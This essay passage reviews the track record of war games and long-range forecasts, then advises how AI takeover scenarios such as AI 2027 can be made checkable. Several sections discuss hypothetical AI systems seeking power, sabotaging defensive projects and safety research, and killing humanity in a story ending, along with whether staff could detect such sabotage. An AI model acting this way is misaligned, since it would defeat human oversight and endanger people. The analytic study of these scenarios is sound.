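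The main scientific objection was that "free-form" games, in which players may try almost anything, can't be repeated. Shubik and Brewer (1971) reported this complaint in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, along with the complaint that such games produce no tangible results. Games with rigid rules can be repeated, but players usually can't explore a possibility that the designers left out. A free-form game that ends in war might have ended in a treaty with other players, and nobody can assemble enough senior officials enough times to find out how often each would happen.

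This objection is much stronger against using games to estimate the probability of war, which would take many games, than against using them to find weaknesses in a plan. If an opponent finds a practical way to defeat the plan even once, the planners have learned of a weakness, however unlikely that game was. They still have to check that the opponent's move would work outside the game.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

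Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he turned from nuclear war to the long-term future. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. The book listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that each expert independently graded every forecast from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a prediction that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). A 3 meant the innovation might still arrive. Albright averaged the grades and counted a forecast as accurate if its average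 was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 forecasts met that standard.

The four best marks went to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. The four worst went to human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and generating power, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence.

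Andy Hines, a professional futurist who knew Albright, thought this score was surprisingly low and graded the list again himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close, so a generous judge could have given Kahn and Wiener nearly three-quarters. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. The experts agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed widely about whether the world had acquired "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

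Whether 45% is a bad result depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but also that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but rejected that reading because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%. Everything on the main list should then have had a chance above 83%, so on this reading they expected at least 83 successes and got 45.

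Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did much better than 50%. He thought this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and each fall in cost let more people experiment with them.

The explanation is plausible, though he found it after seeing the grades. If each field had 11 forecasts and every forecast had the same 45% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one of the nine fields would have 9 or more correct forecasts is about one in eight, so luck could account for some of the gap. But the trends in computing were real and continued. *AI 2027* also relies on trends in computing, which is a point in its favour, although Kahn and Wiener succeeded in foreseeing which machines would exist, not what governments would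 do with them.

### The Delphi study of 1964

RAND published its own long-range forecast, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), three years before *The Year 2000*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Anyone with an unusual opinion has to give reasons, which the others then consider. The method aims to keep the benefits of a discussion without letting the most senior or persuasive person dominate it.

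They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were its consultants. There were six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each had four rounds about two months apart. For many developments, the experts estimated the year by which there would be an even chance of it happening. Here are some of their estimates:

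| Development | Median answer | Middle half of answers | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap birth control, such as the pill | 1970 | 1970 to 1983 | Yes |
| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | No |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | No |
| A machine that reads IQ tests in English and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | No |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | Not on most readings |

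An even chance by 1986 allows for a good deal of delay, so a late arrival doesn't by itself show that the experts were wrong. But some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away. For fusion power, the rule gives:

1964 + 1.8 × 22 ≈ 2004

For the machine that could pass an IQ test, it gives about 2011. Both dates passed without the event.

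The experts allowed for more uncertainty about more distant events. For something a panel expected in *x* years, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For an event with a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, that range would typically be 1988 to 2024.

The answers converged from one round to the next. On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, but this didn't always bring the answers closer to the truth. In the automation panel's third round, the middle half of the answers about the IQ machine ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. In the fourth, after a clearer definition, the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000 and the median moved to 1990, further from what happened. People who see each other's answers can converge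 because someone has a good argument or because they don't like to stand out, and we can't tell which from a narrower range.

In *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), Theodore Gordon looked back at the study in what he called a cursory review. He listed 13 forecasts as on target, including organ transplants, large data banks and automated translation, and five big misses, including fusion power, weather control and a landing on Mars. He was grading his own work and mostly ignored the forecast dates. For example, the panel had given automated translation an even chance of arriving by the first half of the 1970s, but most people couldn't get a usable translation from a computer until decades later.

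The panel also underestimated population growth. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It expected 8 billion by 2100, but Bauman (2020) noted in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that there were already 7.8 billion. The experts had deliberately forecast slower growth than the past trend implied.

Many of the other forecasts are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives several examples from the 1964 study. "General immunization" could mean one universal vaccine or widespread vaccination against several diseases. "Reliable" weather forecasts could mean almost any level of accuracy. A data store with "wide access" might have thousands of users or billions, and the date it arrived would differ by decades depending on which was meant.

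Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their predictions were reliable, and they criticised their own ambiguous questions at length. But they combined the most important forecasts into a picture of the world in 1984, with a permanent base on the Moon, crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and widespread use of drugs to control personality. They included each item because the experts thought it had at least an even chance of happening by then. The whole picture was far less likely than any single forecast in it. If ten such items were independent and each had a 60% chance, the chance of all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

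Other tests of Delphi gave mixed results. Dalkey and Brown's *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971) found that it worked at least as well for short-range predictions as for facts that people could look up. But *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that when researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 study, they concluded that the forecasts had been too optimistic. Many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

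### The Naval War College before 1941

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, gave war games their most famous praise. Between the wars, students at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, moved model ships across a marked floor while umpires worked out the damage. Their usual opponent was "Orange", which stood for Japan. Nimitz, a student there in the early 1920s, later told the college that officers had fought Japan in the college's game rooms in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", apart from the kamikaze attacks.

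The games helped to expose a weakness in the Navy's plan. In the 1920s, the American fleet in the games often sailed straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. Players found that it would arrive with damaged ships, thousands of miles from the nearest large repair yard, and face a fresh enemy close to its own home. By the mid-1930s the Navy was planning a slower advance that would capture islands and build bases on the way, which is roughly how it later fought. The games were only part of the reason for the change, because staff planners and large exercises at sea pointed to the same problem.

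Nimitz's remark, though, overstates how well the games predicted the war. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the commanders there. The Americans had also greatly underestimated how well the Japanese had trained for night fighting, and in August 1942 Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island. The games also gave little idea of how important American submarines would become in sinking Japan's merchant ships. Nimitz was speaking after winning the war, to the college that had trained him. He and his colleagues probably gained long practice in thinking about supply, distance and damage in the Pacific, which would have been useful even in battles that nobody had played.

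### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

In early 1964 the Johnson administration was considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, argued that a credible threat to the North's factories would make its leaders call off the guerrillas in the South. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, used two games that year to test such ideas.

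The first game ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 people from the armed forces, government and intelligence agencies, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. Most were working-level officials, and the officers ranged from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals. Harold Ford, who worked on the CIA's Vietnam estimates at the time, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the American team included firm believers in air power. Its bombers did a lot of damage, but North Vietnam kept increasing the pressure on the South. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

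General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that the game was rigged. The umpires could have influenced the result, since they decided how much damage the bombing did and had no fixed rules to follow. But two CIA officers who had taken part complained that the players had been too optimistic about bombing. They wrote to the agency's director that most of the guerrillas' strength came from within South Vietnam, so even cutting off all support from the North would not guarantee victory. They also thought the players had seriously underestimated the effect of public opinion in the United States and abroad.

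The second game, SIGMA II, took place in September with much more senior players, including LeMay; Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. A history published by the CIA reports that this game also ended in stalemate. Robert Myers, one of the agency's participants, concluded that bombing the North would have only a limited effect and that sending up to five American divisions "would not materially change the situation".

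In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed Marines in South Vietnam. It eventually had more than half a million troops in the South but did not win. The finding that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up held throughout the three-year campaign.

The games also produced similar results despite changes in the scenarios, rules and players, according to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), which looked at the whole SIGMA series from 1962 to 1967. As early as 1962, the team playing the communists explained that it was trying to win, even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose. This consistency only partly answers the objection that nobody can repeat a free-form game, because officials from the same government kept playing games run by the same organisation, and they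 could have shared a mistake.

In March 1964, before either of that year's games, a small group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department reached the same conclusion. They spent about two weeks studying Rostow's plan and decided that bombing would not work. They argued that North Vietnam's leaders cared more about controlling the whole country than about their factories. They also warned that the United States would find it hard to stop once it had started. As with Shell and the oil shock, careful analysis of what the other side wanted produced the main insight without a game or a scenario.

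### Why the policy did not change

Some officials did take the games seriously. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why they were considering air attacks when a recent war game had shown they were ineffective. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Ball's October 1964 memorandum lists his four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, and working for a political settlement. Ball later recalled that Rusk and Bundy had dismissed the memorandum as a distraction from the question of how to win.

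Other players rejected the findings outright. Schneider and Ganz name LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, among those who called the games useless or biased. Some complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

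Better communication might not have been enough. In November 1964 a panel of intelligence officers in a working group on Vietnam again doubted that bombing would work. According to the CIA history, the group's job was to recommend how to expand the war, not whether to. Rusk, McNamara and the group's chairman, William Bundy (McGeorge's brother), left out the panel's doubts when they briefed Johnson, and the final report omitted them too.

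Johnson was sceptical of bombing. In a cable of 30 December he wrote that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air", and that he was ready to send more troops instead. He agreed with the games about bombing, but his conclusion was one that Myers had already questioned after SIGMA II. A game can show that a plan is likely to fail without making the alternatives more attractive. For Johnson and his advisers, the main alternative was to accept losing South Vietnam, which they believed would endanger the rest of Southeast Asia, so they kept looking for a form of escalation that might work.

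### RAND's games on the Baltic states

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND used war games to study whether NATO could defend Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson (2016) reported the results in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*. From summer 2014 to spring 2015, military and civilian experts played both sides several times on a map, with rules for movement and combat. NATO had about a week's warning and could use the local armies and any forces it could bring in quickly, mostly light infantry.

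In Shlapak and Johnson's war games, Russian forces never took longer than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga. NATO's infantry could neither stop Russian armour in the open nor move fast enough to retreat. NATO would have had to choose between a bloody counterattack, a threat to use nuclear weapons, and accepting defeat at least for a time. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armour, could prevent such a quick defeat if they were in place when the fighting started. The extra armoured forces would cost roughly $2.7 billion a year.

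Several different teams had the same problem, which is better evidence of a weakness than a single game would be. The games don't show that Russia intended to attack, because they began with an invasion. In *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East* (2016), Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, doubted that Russia would plan a small, quick war in the Baltic states and hope that NATO would accept the result. He argued that if Russia expected to fight the whole alliance, it would use a much larger force, and seven brigades might not be enough.

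In July 2016 NATO decided to station a multinational battalion in each Baltic state and one in Poland. Politicians and journalists had been citing the 60-hour figure for months, and it probably strengthened the case. But NATO had been reinforcing its eastern members since 2014, and the US government announced a large increase in its spending on European defence at about the time the RAND study came out. NATO also did not adopt Shlapak and Johnson's main recommendation, which was a far larger force. The four battalions could ensure that any attack would kill soldiers from many NATO countries, but they could not hold back the Russian army.

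### What happened at Kyiv

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested what experts believed about the Russian army. American intelligence agencies correctly warned of the invasion when many others doubted it would happen. But General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops landed at an airfield on the edge of the city on the first day, and ground forces got near the city soon afterwards. They never captured Kyiv, and by early April they had withdrawn from the area around it.

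Shlapak and Johnson's 60-hour figure was for Russian forces reaching the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, though people often repeat it as the time Russia would need to conquer the Baltic states. A forecast that Russian forces would reach the outskirts of Kyiv within 60 hours would have been right about their arrival, but it would have badly misled anyone who took that to mean Russia would win.

Russia's failure at Kyiv doesn't refute the Baltic games, because Ukraine is much larger than the three Baltic states together and its army had been fighting Russian-backed forces for eight years. But the designers of any game on a map have to decide beforehand how well each unit will fight. If their rules overrate an army's supply, training or leadership, playing the game again with different people will repeat the mistake. Games that agree are therefore weaker evidence when they all use the same rules.

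### The games that people retell

In SIGMA II, the officer playing the president sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar. Johnson sent one on 8 March, ten days later. The dates are close, but people have exaggerated how close. The Hoover Institution, which now holds material from the games, says that they "accurately predicted the dates" of both the bombing campaign and the Marine landing. The match is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the players included some of the officials who were planning the real war and knew what options the president had.

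Retelling also affects which games anyone hears about. Suppose a defence ministry runs 200 games over several decades, and each has a 2% chance of closely matching a later event by luck. The chance that at least one of them will do so is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Historians will then write about that one, and hardly anyone will look for the other 199. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government has little reason to release a game about a war that never happened. Each game also contains dozens of events, so someone who knows what happened later can pick out the few that fit.

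This matters more for claims that a game predicted the future than for claims that it exposed a weakness. Players who found that the American fleet would reach the Philippines short of repairs had found a real problem, whether or not Japan ever attacked. But checking whether a game foresaw the future requires comparing it with all the other games, and for most armed forces no full list is public. Kahn and Wiener's predictions are unusual because all 100 were in print, so Albright could grade every one. Someone quoting only one prediction could make them look prophetic by choosing the satellite broadcasts or absurd by choosing the hibernation.

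## Building a scenario that can be checked

Vague wording made some of Kahn and Wiener's predictions hard to grade. Writers of AI scenarios can make their work easier to check by settling certain choices early and recording them. *AI 2027* is a useful case because its writers have described how they worked, published the models behind the story, and answered critics at length. They handled some of these choices well and left others until after publication.

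### Fixing the purpose

The purpose comes first because it determines what would count as failure. Someone testing a policy needs several different scenarios, while someone making a forecast needs the most likely one. Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with four others, explained the team's purposes in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team thought nobody had worked through an AI takeover to the end in a way they found plausible. They wanted to give critics something definite to disagree with, help people who agreed with them decide what to work on, and reach readers who would not finish an abstract argument.

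These aims conflict, because the details that hold a reader's attention also make the story less probable. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team then wrote further drafts, and Scott Alexander rewrote several of them, including the last, to make them more engaging. Writers who want both accuracy and a large audience should list their claims plainly before anyone makes them vivid. Otherwise, readers may struggle to tell later which sentences were forecasts.

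### Sorting what is settled from what is uncertain

The next step is to list the forces that could shape the outcome. CFG (the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels) started its AI scenarios with a list of 25. The writer then separates predetermined elements, like Wack's rain on the upper Ganges, from real uncertainties. In AI, the best candidates for predetermined elements are physical, such as data centres already under construction. Even a steady trend is a weaker candidate. Lifland expects the growth in computing power and research staff to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then, because companies can't keep increasing their spending at recent rates.

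The *AI 2027* team made their forecasts of computing power early and copied them into the story. Their hardest uncertainty was what an advanced AI would want. They wrote out several hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely, in which AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team published the other hypotheses in a supplement, so readers can see what the story left out. This is a good way to handle an uncertainty when there isn't room to write a scenario for each possibility.

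### How many scenarios to write

Shell's planners began with sets of six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s they usually wrote three, but managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 they usually wrote two, which Wilkinson and Kupers think are easier to remember and use. They also advise against writing one good future and one bad one, because people would learn nothing from the good one and wouldn't want to explore the bad one.

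*AI 2027* has roughly the pair of endings they warn against. Lifland said the team wrote the second ending to show what success would require, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also learned from trying to write a version in which making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months, because they could not find believable government behaviour that would allow so long a delay. The published version therefore depends on luck. Max Harms, in his comments for MIRI, wrote that it contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

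The failed drafts were informative in the same way as Shell's three miracles, because they showed what a safe outcome would need. But a few writers failing to imagine a long delay is weak evidence that one can't happen.

The endings also share everything before the fork, including the automation of coding in March 2027. A second story in which coding was automated in the 2030s would have covered more of what readers disagree about. The AI Futures Project has since published other stories, including one in October 2025 about how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world.

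Scenarios also go out of date. Wilkinson and Kupers found that people cling to scenarios they know well, although scenarios are meant to make people think afresh. Shell used to write new ones on a regular schedule, but in the decade before 2013 it switched to updating or discarding them as needed. Writers should therefore state when they stopped taking in new information (CFG gives April 2025) and what would make them withdraw or rewrite the scenario.

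### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period of *AI 2027*, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it all and started again. Writing forward helps keep writers from working towards a chosen ending, but it helps less on a second pass, because they already know how the first draft ended. If they keep that draft, they can at least see which early events they changed and ask why.

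Choosing the most likely event at every point also makes a story too tame, as Harms had warned. Lifland agrees. In his example, something extreme has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen, but over two years the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

He thinks the team should perhaps have "sampled more crazy things happening", though critics could easily have attacked each one. A writer could do this sampling by listing possible shocks, giving each a monthly probability, and using random numbers to determine which ones occur. Publishing the list would show readers that a particular war or market crash was drawn at random and was not a prediction.

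### Giving every actor a chance to respond

A lone writer easily forgets that other people will react. The *AI 2027* team took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the actors in a scenario and decide what each does. Even so, one critic thought the story had left out how nearly everybody on Earth would respond.

In *My response to AI 2027*, an essay on his website, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. In the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 the AI still kills nearly everyone with germs that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin set aside when superhuman AI would arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default.

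Buterin listed defences that such a world ought to have. Better ventilation and germ-killing lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests that tell infected people to stay at home by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.8, and a disease dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case. These factors are guesses, and an AI could design a germ to get around the defences. But Buterin's argument doesn't require people to win outright, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail even in part. He made similar arguments about hacking, where programmers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it, and about persuasion, where a loyal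 AI of their own could warn people of manipulation.

Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The most capable systems all work against people, so the attacker would have to supply the wearable devices and virus detectors, and it would sabotage the ones that mattered. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, which the team had kept simple partly to save words. He also agreed that a slower arrival would leave more time to build defences.

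Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, suggested in the discussion that OpenBrain's staff could catch the sabotage by asking both the AI and human experts for defensive projects. If the AI's list of the 50 most promising projects missed a good idea, the staff would become suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on which omissions were suspicious. He compared the staff to members of the public today who want OpenAI to limit its power but can't agree on whether its failure to do so is sinister. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a company has far more power over its own AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

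In this exchange, the two sides turned out to disagree about whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal ability would exist outside the attacker's control. The scenario depends on there being none. The bioweapon is an illustrative detail, and Lifland considers the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals. Buterin was right that the story doesn't show defenders trying hard and failing, and it should have included Kokotajlo's explanation of why they would fail, with a probability. For each period, a writer can note what every important actor knows, what they could do about it, and why they don't do it or why it fails.

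Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version in three to five pages. One page would describe defences that people could start building now, one would describe where events would depart from *AI 2027*, and the rest would describe what happened up to 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive AI in time. The challenge is fair because a defence also has many steps.

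### Attaching numbers

Numbers for dates before the end let readers check a scenario early. *AI 2027* has running figures in a side panel and five research supplements, the most disputed of which forecasts when AI would automate coding. Lifland told AXRP that most of the work on this timelines model came late, when moving the story's dates would have taken a lot of effort. The team used the model mainly to explain its reasoning, so the model's agreement with the story is weaker support than it would be if the team had built the model first and written the story to match.

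The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete with a given reliability. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2025 the horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how fast the horizon would grow and how long a superhuman coder's would have to be. They then allowed for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

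For the first estimate, Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take the same amount of progress, 45% that each would take 10% less than the one before, and 10% that doublings would get harder. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, and before allowing for any help from AI, the two main cases compare like this:

| Time horizon | Months if all doublings take 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less |
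|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (5 doublings) | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 6 working weeks (10 doublings) | 45 | 29.3 |
| 4 working years (15 doublings) | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| 130 working years (20 doublings) | 90 | 39.5 |
| No limit | Never | 45 |

The last figure is the sum of infinitely many shrinking doublings:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

An infinite horizon means that an AI can do tasks of any length that people can do, with at least 80% reliability. Lifland thinks AI must reach this point if it becomes better than people at everything. He also thinks the later doublings should be easier, because long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and those skills carry over between them.

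### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that December.

One of titotal's objections is that the 45-month limit depends on the first doubling time and how fast doubling times shrink, but not on the starting horizon. Under the formula, an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. The team replied that anyone who assumes a lower starting point should also assume a longer first doubling, because how hard the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This is sensible, but the formula doesn't make that adjustment, so the forecaster has to.

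The formula also depends heavily on the 10%, which was a judgment. Lifland later estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, without first working out what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit would be 64 months if the 7% rate applied throughout and 15 months if the 30% rate did.

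titotal also showed that many different curves fit the few past measurements about equally well but lead to very different futures. The team agreed. They nevertheless thought they should have given more than 45% to shrinking doublings, because they relied on the argument about AI that surpasses people more than on the fit to past data.

When titotal ran the model backwards, it matched the past poorly, which exposed a programming error. The team estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87 and gives a speed of 1.87. The program had therefore overstated how much AI sped up research in the years before a superhuman coder. Correcting this alone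 made the median date nine months later.

The best-known graph showed time horizons rising steeply towards 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly compared new AI systems with its curve. But titotal pointed out that the curve did not come from the model. The team confirmed that Lifland had drawn it as a simplified illustration, with each doubling of the horizon meant to be 15% quicker than the last, and had run out of time to replace it. Long after the critique, they found that the code had instead made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% quicker, so the curve rose too fast in 2025.

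They apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened their case. The model's central path was lower in 2025, so the same new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early arrival. That may be true, but anyone who compared new systems with the published curve was not testing the model's forecast. A writer who wants readers to check a scenario should publish a curve taken directly from the model, with its range of uncertainty.

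The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, along with a few improvements by the team, moved the simpler model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team considered this normal for a young field. titotal had concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question, because someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, whether or not they put a number on it. A rough model may be better than an unexamined hunch, but readers could not have known how rough this one was until someone spent weeks inspecting it.

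### The model of December 2025

AI Futures Project then replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste to choose good experiments and learn from them, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. With every setting at its middle value, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The old model had given January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they stayed constant.

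The team broke down the larger gap of about five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only the last row includes slower progress than the team had expected, which accounts for about 0.6 years. Most of the rest came from modelling the same world differently. For example, the old model included an assumption nobody had noticed, that software improvements don't get harder to find. When a change in method can move the answer by five years, the range of dates from any single version is probably too narrow. The team has kept revising its forecasts since then, so the December figures are mainly useful for showing how much the method matters.

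### The most likely year and the median year

People who had read only the title of *AI 2027* often thought its writers were confident about the year, although it was only their most likely one. Their medians were later because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years sooner. Discouraging news can also move the median while leaving the most likely year unchanged, as in these two made-up forecasts by the same person:

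| Forecast | 2026 or earlier | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 27% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 21% |
| After | 12% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 8% | 29% |

The most likely single year is 2027 in both forecasts. But the median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2027 in the first (25 + 27 = 52) and 2028 in the second (12 + 24 + 16 = 52). Kokotajlo's median moved in the same way while the team was writing. Lifland's median for AGI was already 2031 when the story came out.

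Newspapers repeated the confusion when they covered the new model, despite the correction that the team had put on its website in November 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), four newspapers compared the old most likely year with the date that the new model gives when every setting has its middle value, which can differ from the median of thousands of runs with varied settings. They also presented that date as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. One of the four, the *Washington Post*, also compared the old most likely year with a new median that Kokotajlo had given on Twitter. Comparing an old most likely year with a new median exaggerates the change. Going from mid-2027 to Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years. His median at publication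 was 2028, so it moved by only about two and a half years.

The newspapers made mistakes, but the team admitted it had not reported its old median forecasts prominently. A writer can prevent most such mistakes by putting three figures beside the title: the year in the story, the median forecast, and the probability that the event happens by the story's date. Dating later events from a milestone, as in "eight months after AI automates coding", would also help, because the writer could then move the milestone without rewriting everything. This works less well if the speed of later events depends on when the milestone arrives. Lifland thinks it does, because an early arrival would suggest that AI progress is easy in general, though Kokotajlo is less sure.

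### Marking the essential steps

The writer should mark in the text which steps the conclusion depends on. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to give their most likely view on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether AI would have the wrong goals, and had filled in many other details that they knew were unlikely. That helps readers interpret the story, but he said it more than a year after publication. *AI 2027* does warn in its notes that uncertainty grows as the story goes on. If it had also labelled each essential step and given its probability given the earlier ones, critics could have focused on those steps and calculated the joint probability.

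### Naming signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. Kokotajlo named several in December 2025. He would count it as evidence that AGI will come earlier if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. He also wanted to watch time horizons and how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

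The revenue signpost is the best of these because it has a threshold in each direction and a date. Its value depends on how much more likely it is in one scenario than in the other. Suppose a reader gives a fast and a slow scenario equal chances, and thinks fourfold growth has a 60% chance in the fast one and 20% in the slow one. If it happens, the probability of the fast scenario rises to:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

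If fourfold growth were equally likely in both, seeing it would leave the reader at 50%.

People must also still be able to measure a signpost when the time comes. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and having people attempt them is much more expensive. People might then not be able to tell steady growth from the sudden rise his theory predicts. A writer who relies on one measurement should name a substitute in advance.

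### Rewriting a vague claim

Takeover stories often include a claim like "competition will make AI companies ignore the warning signs". It sounds reasonable, but almost any behaviour by a company could seem to confirm it. Here is one way to turn it into a step that people can check, with made-up probabilities:

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Condition | Between 1 January 2027 and 30 September 2028, one of the three AI developers with the most computing power, or an outside evaluator, publicly reports that the developer's AI deliberately sabotaged safety research during real work |
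| Event | The developer is still using the same version of that AI for its own research 90 days after the report |
| Date | By 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 60% if the condition is met |
| Signpost | By the end of 2027, a leading developer stops using an AI in its own research because of a milder warning sign, in which case the 60% should fall |

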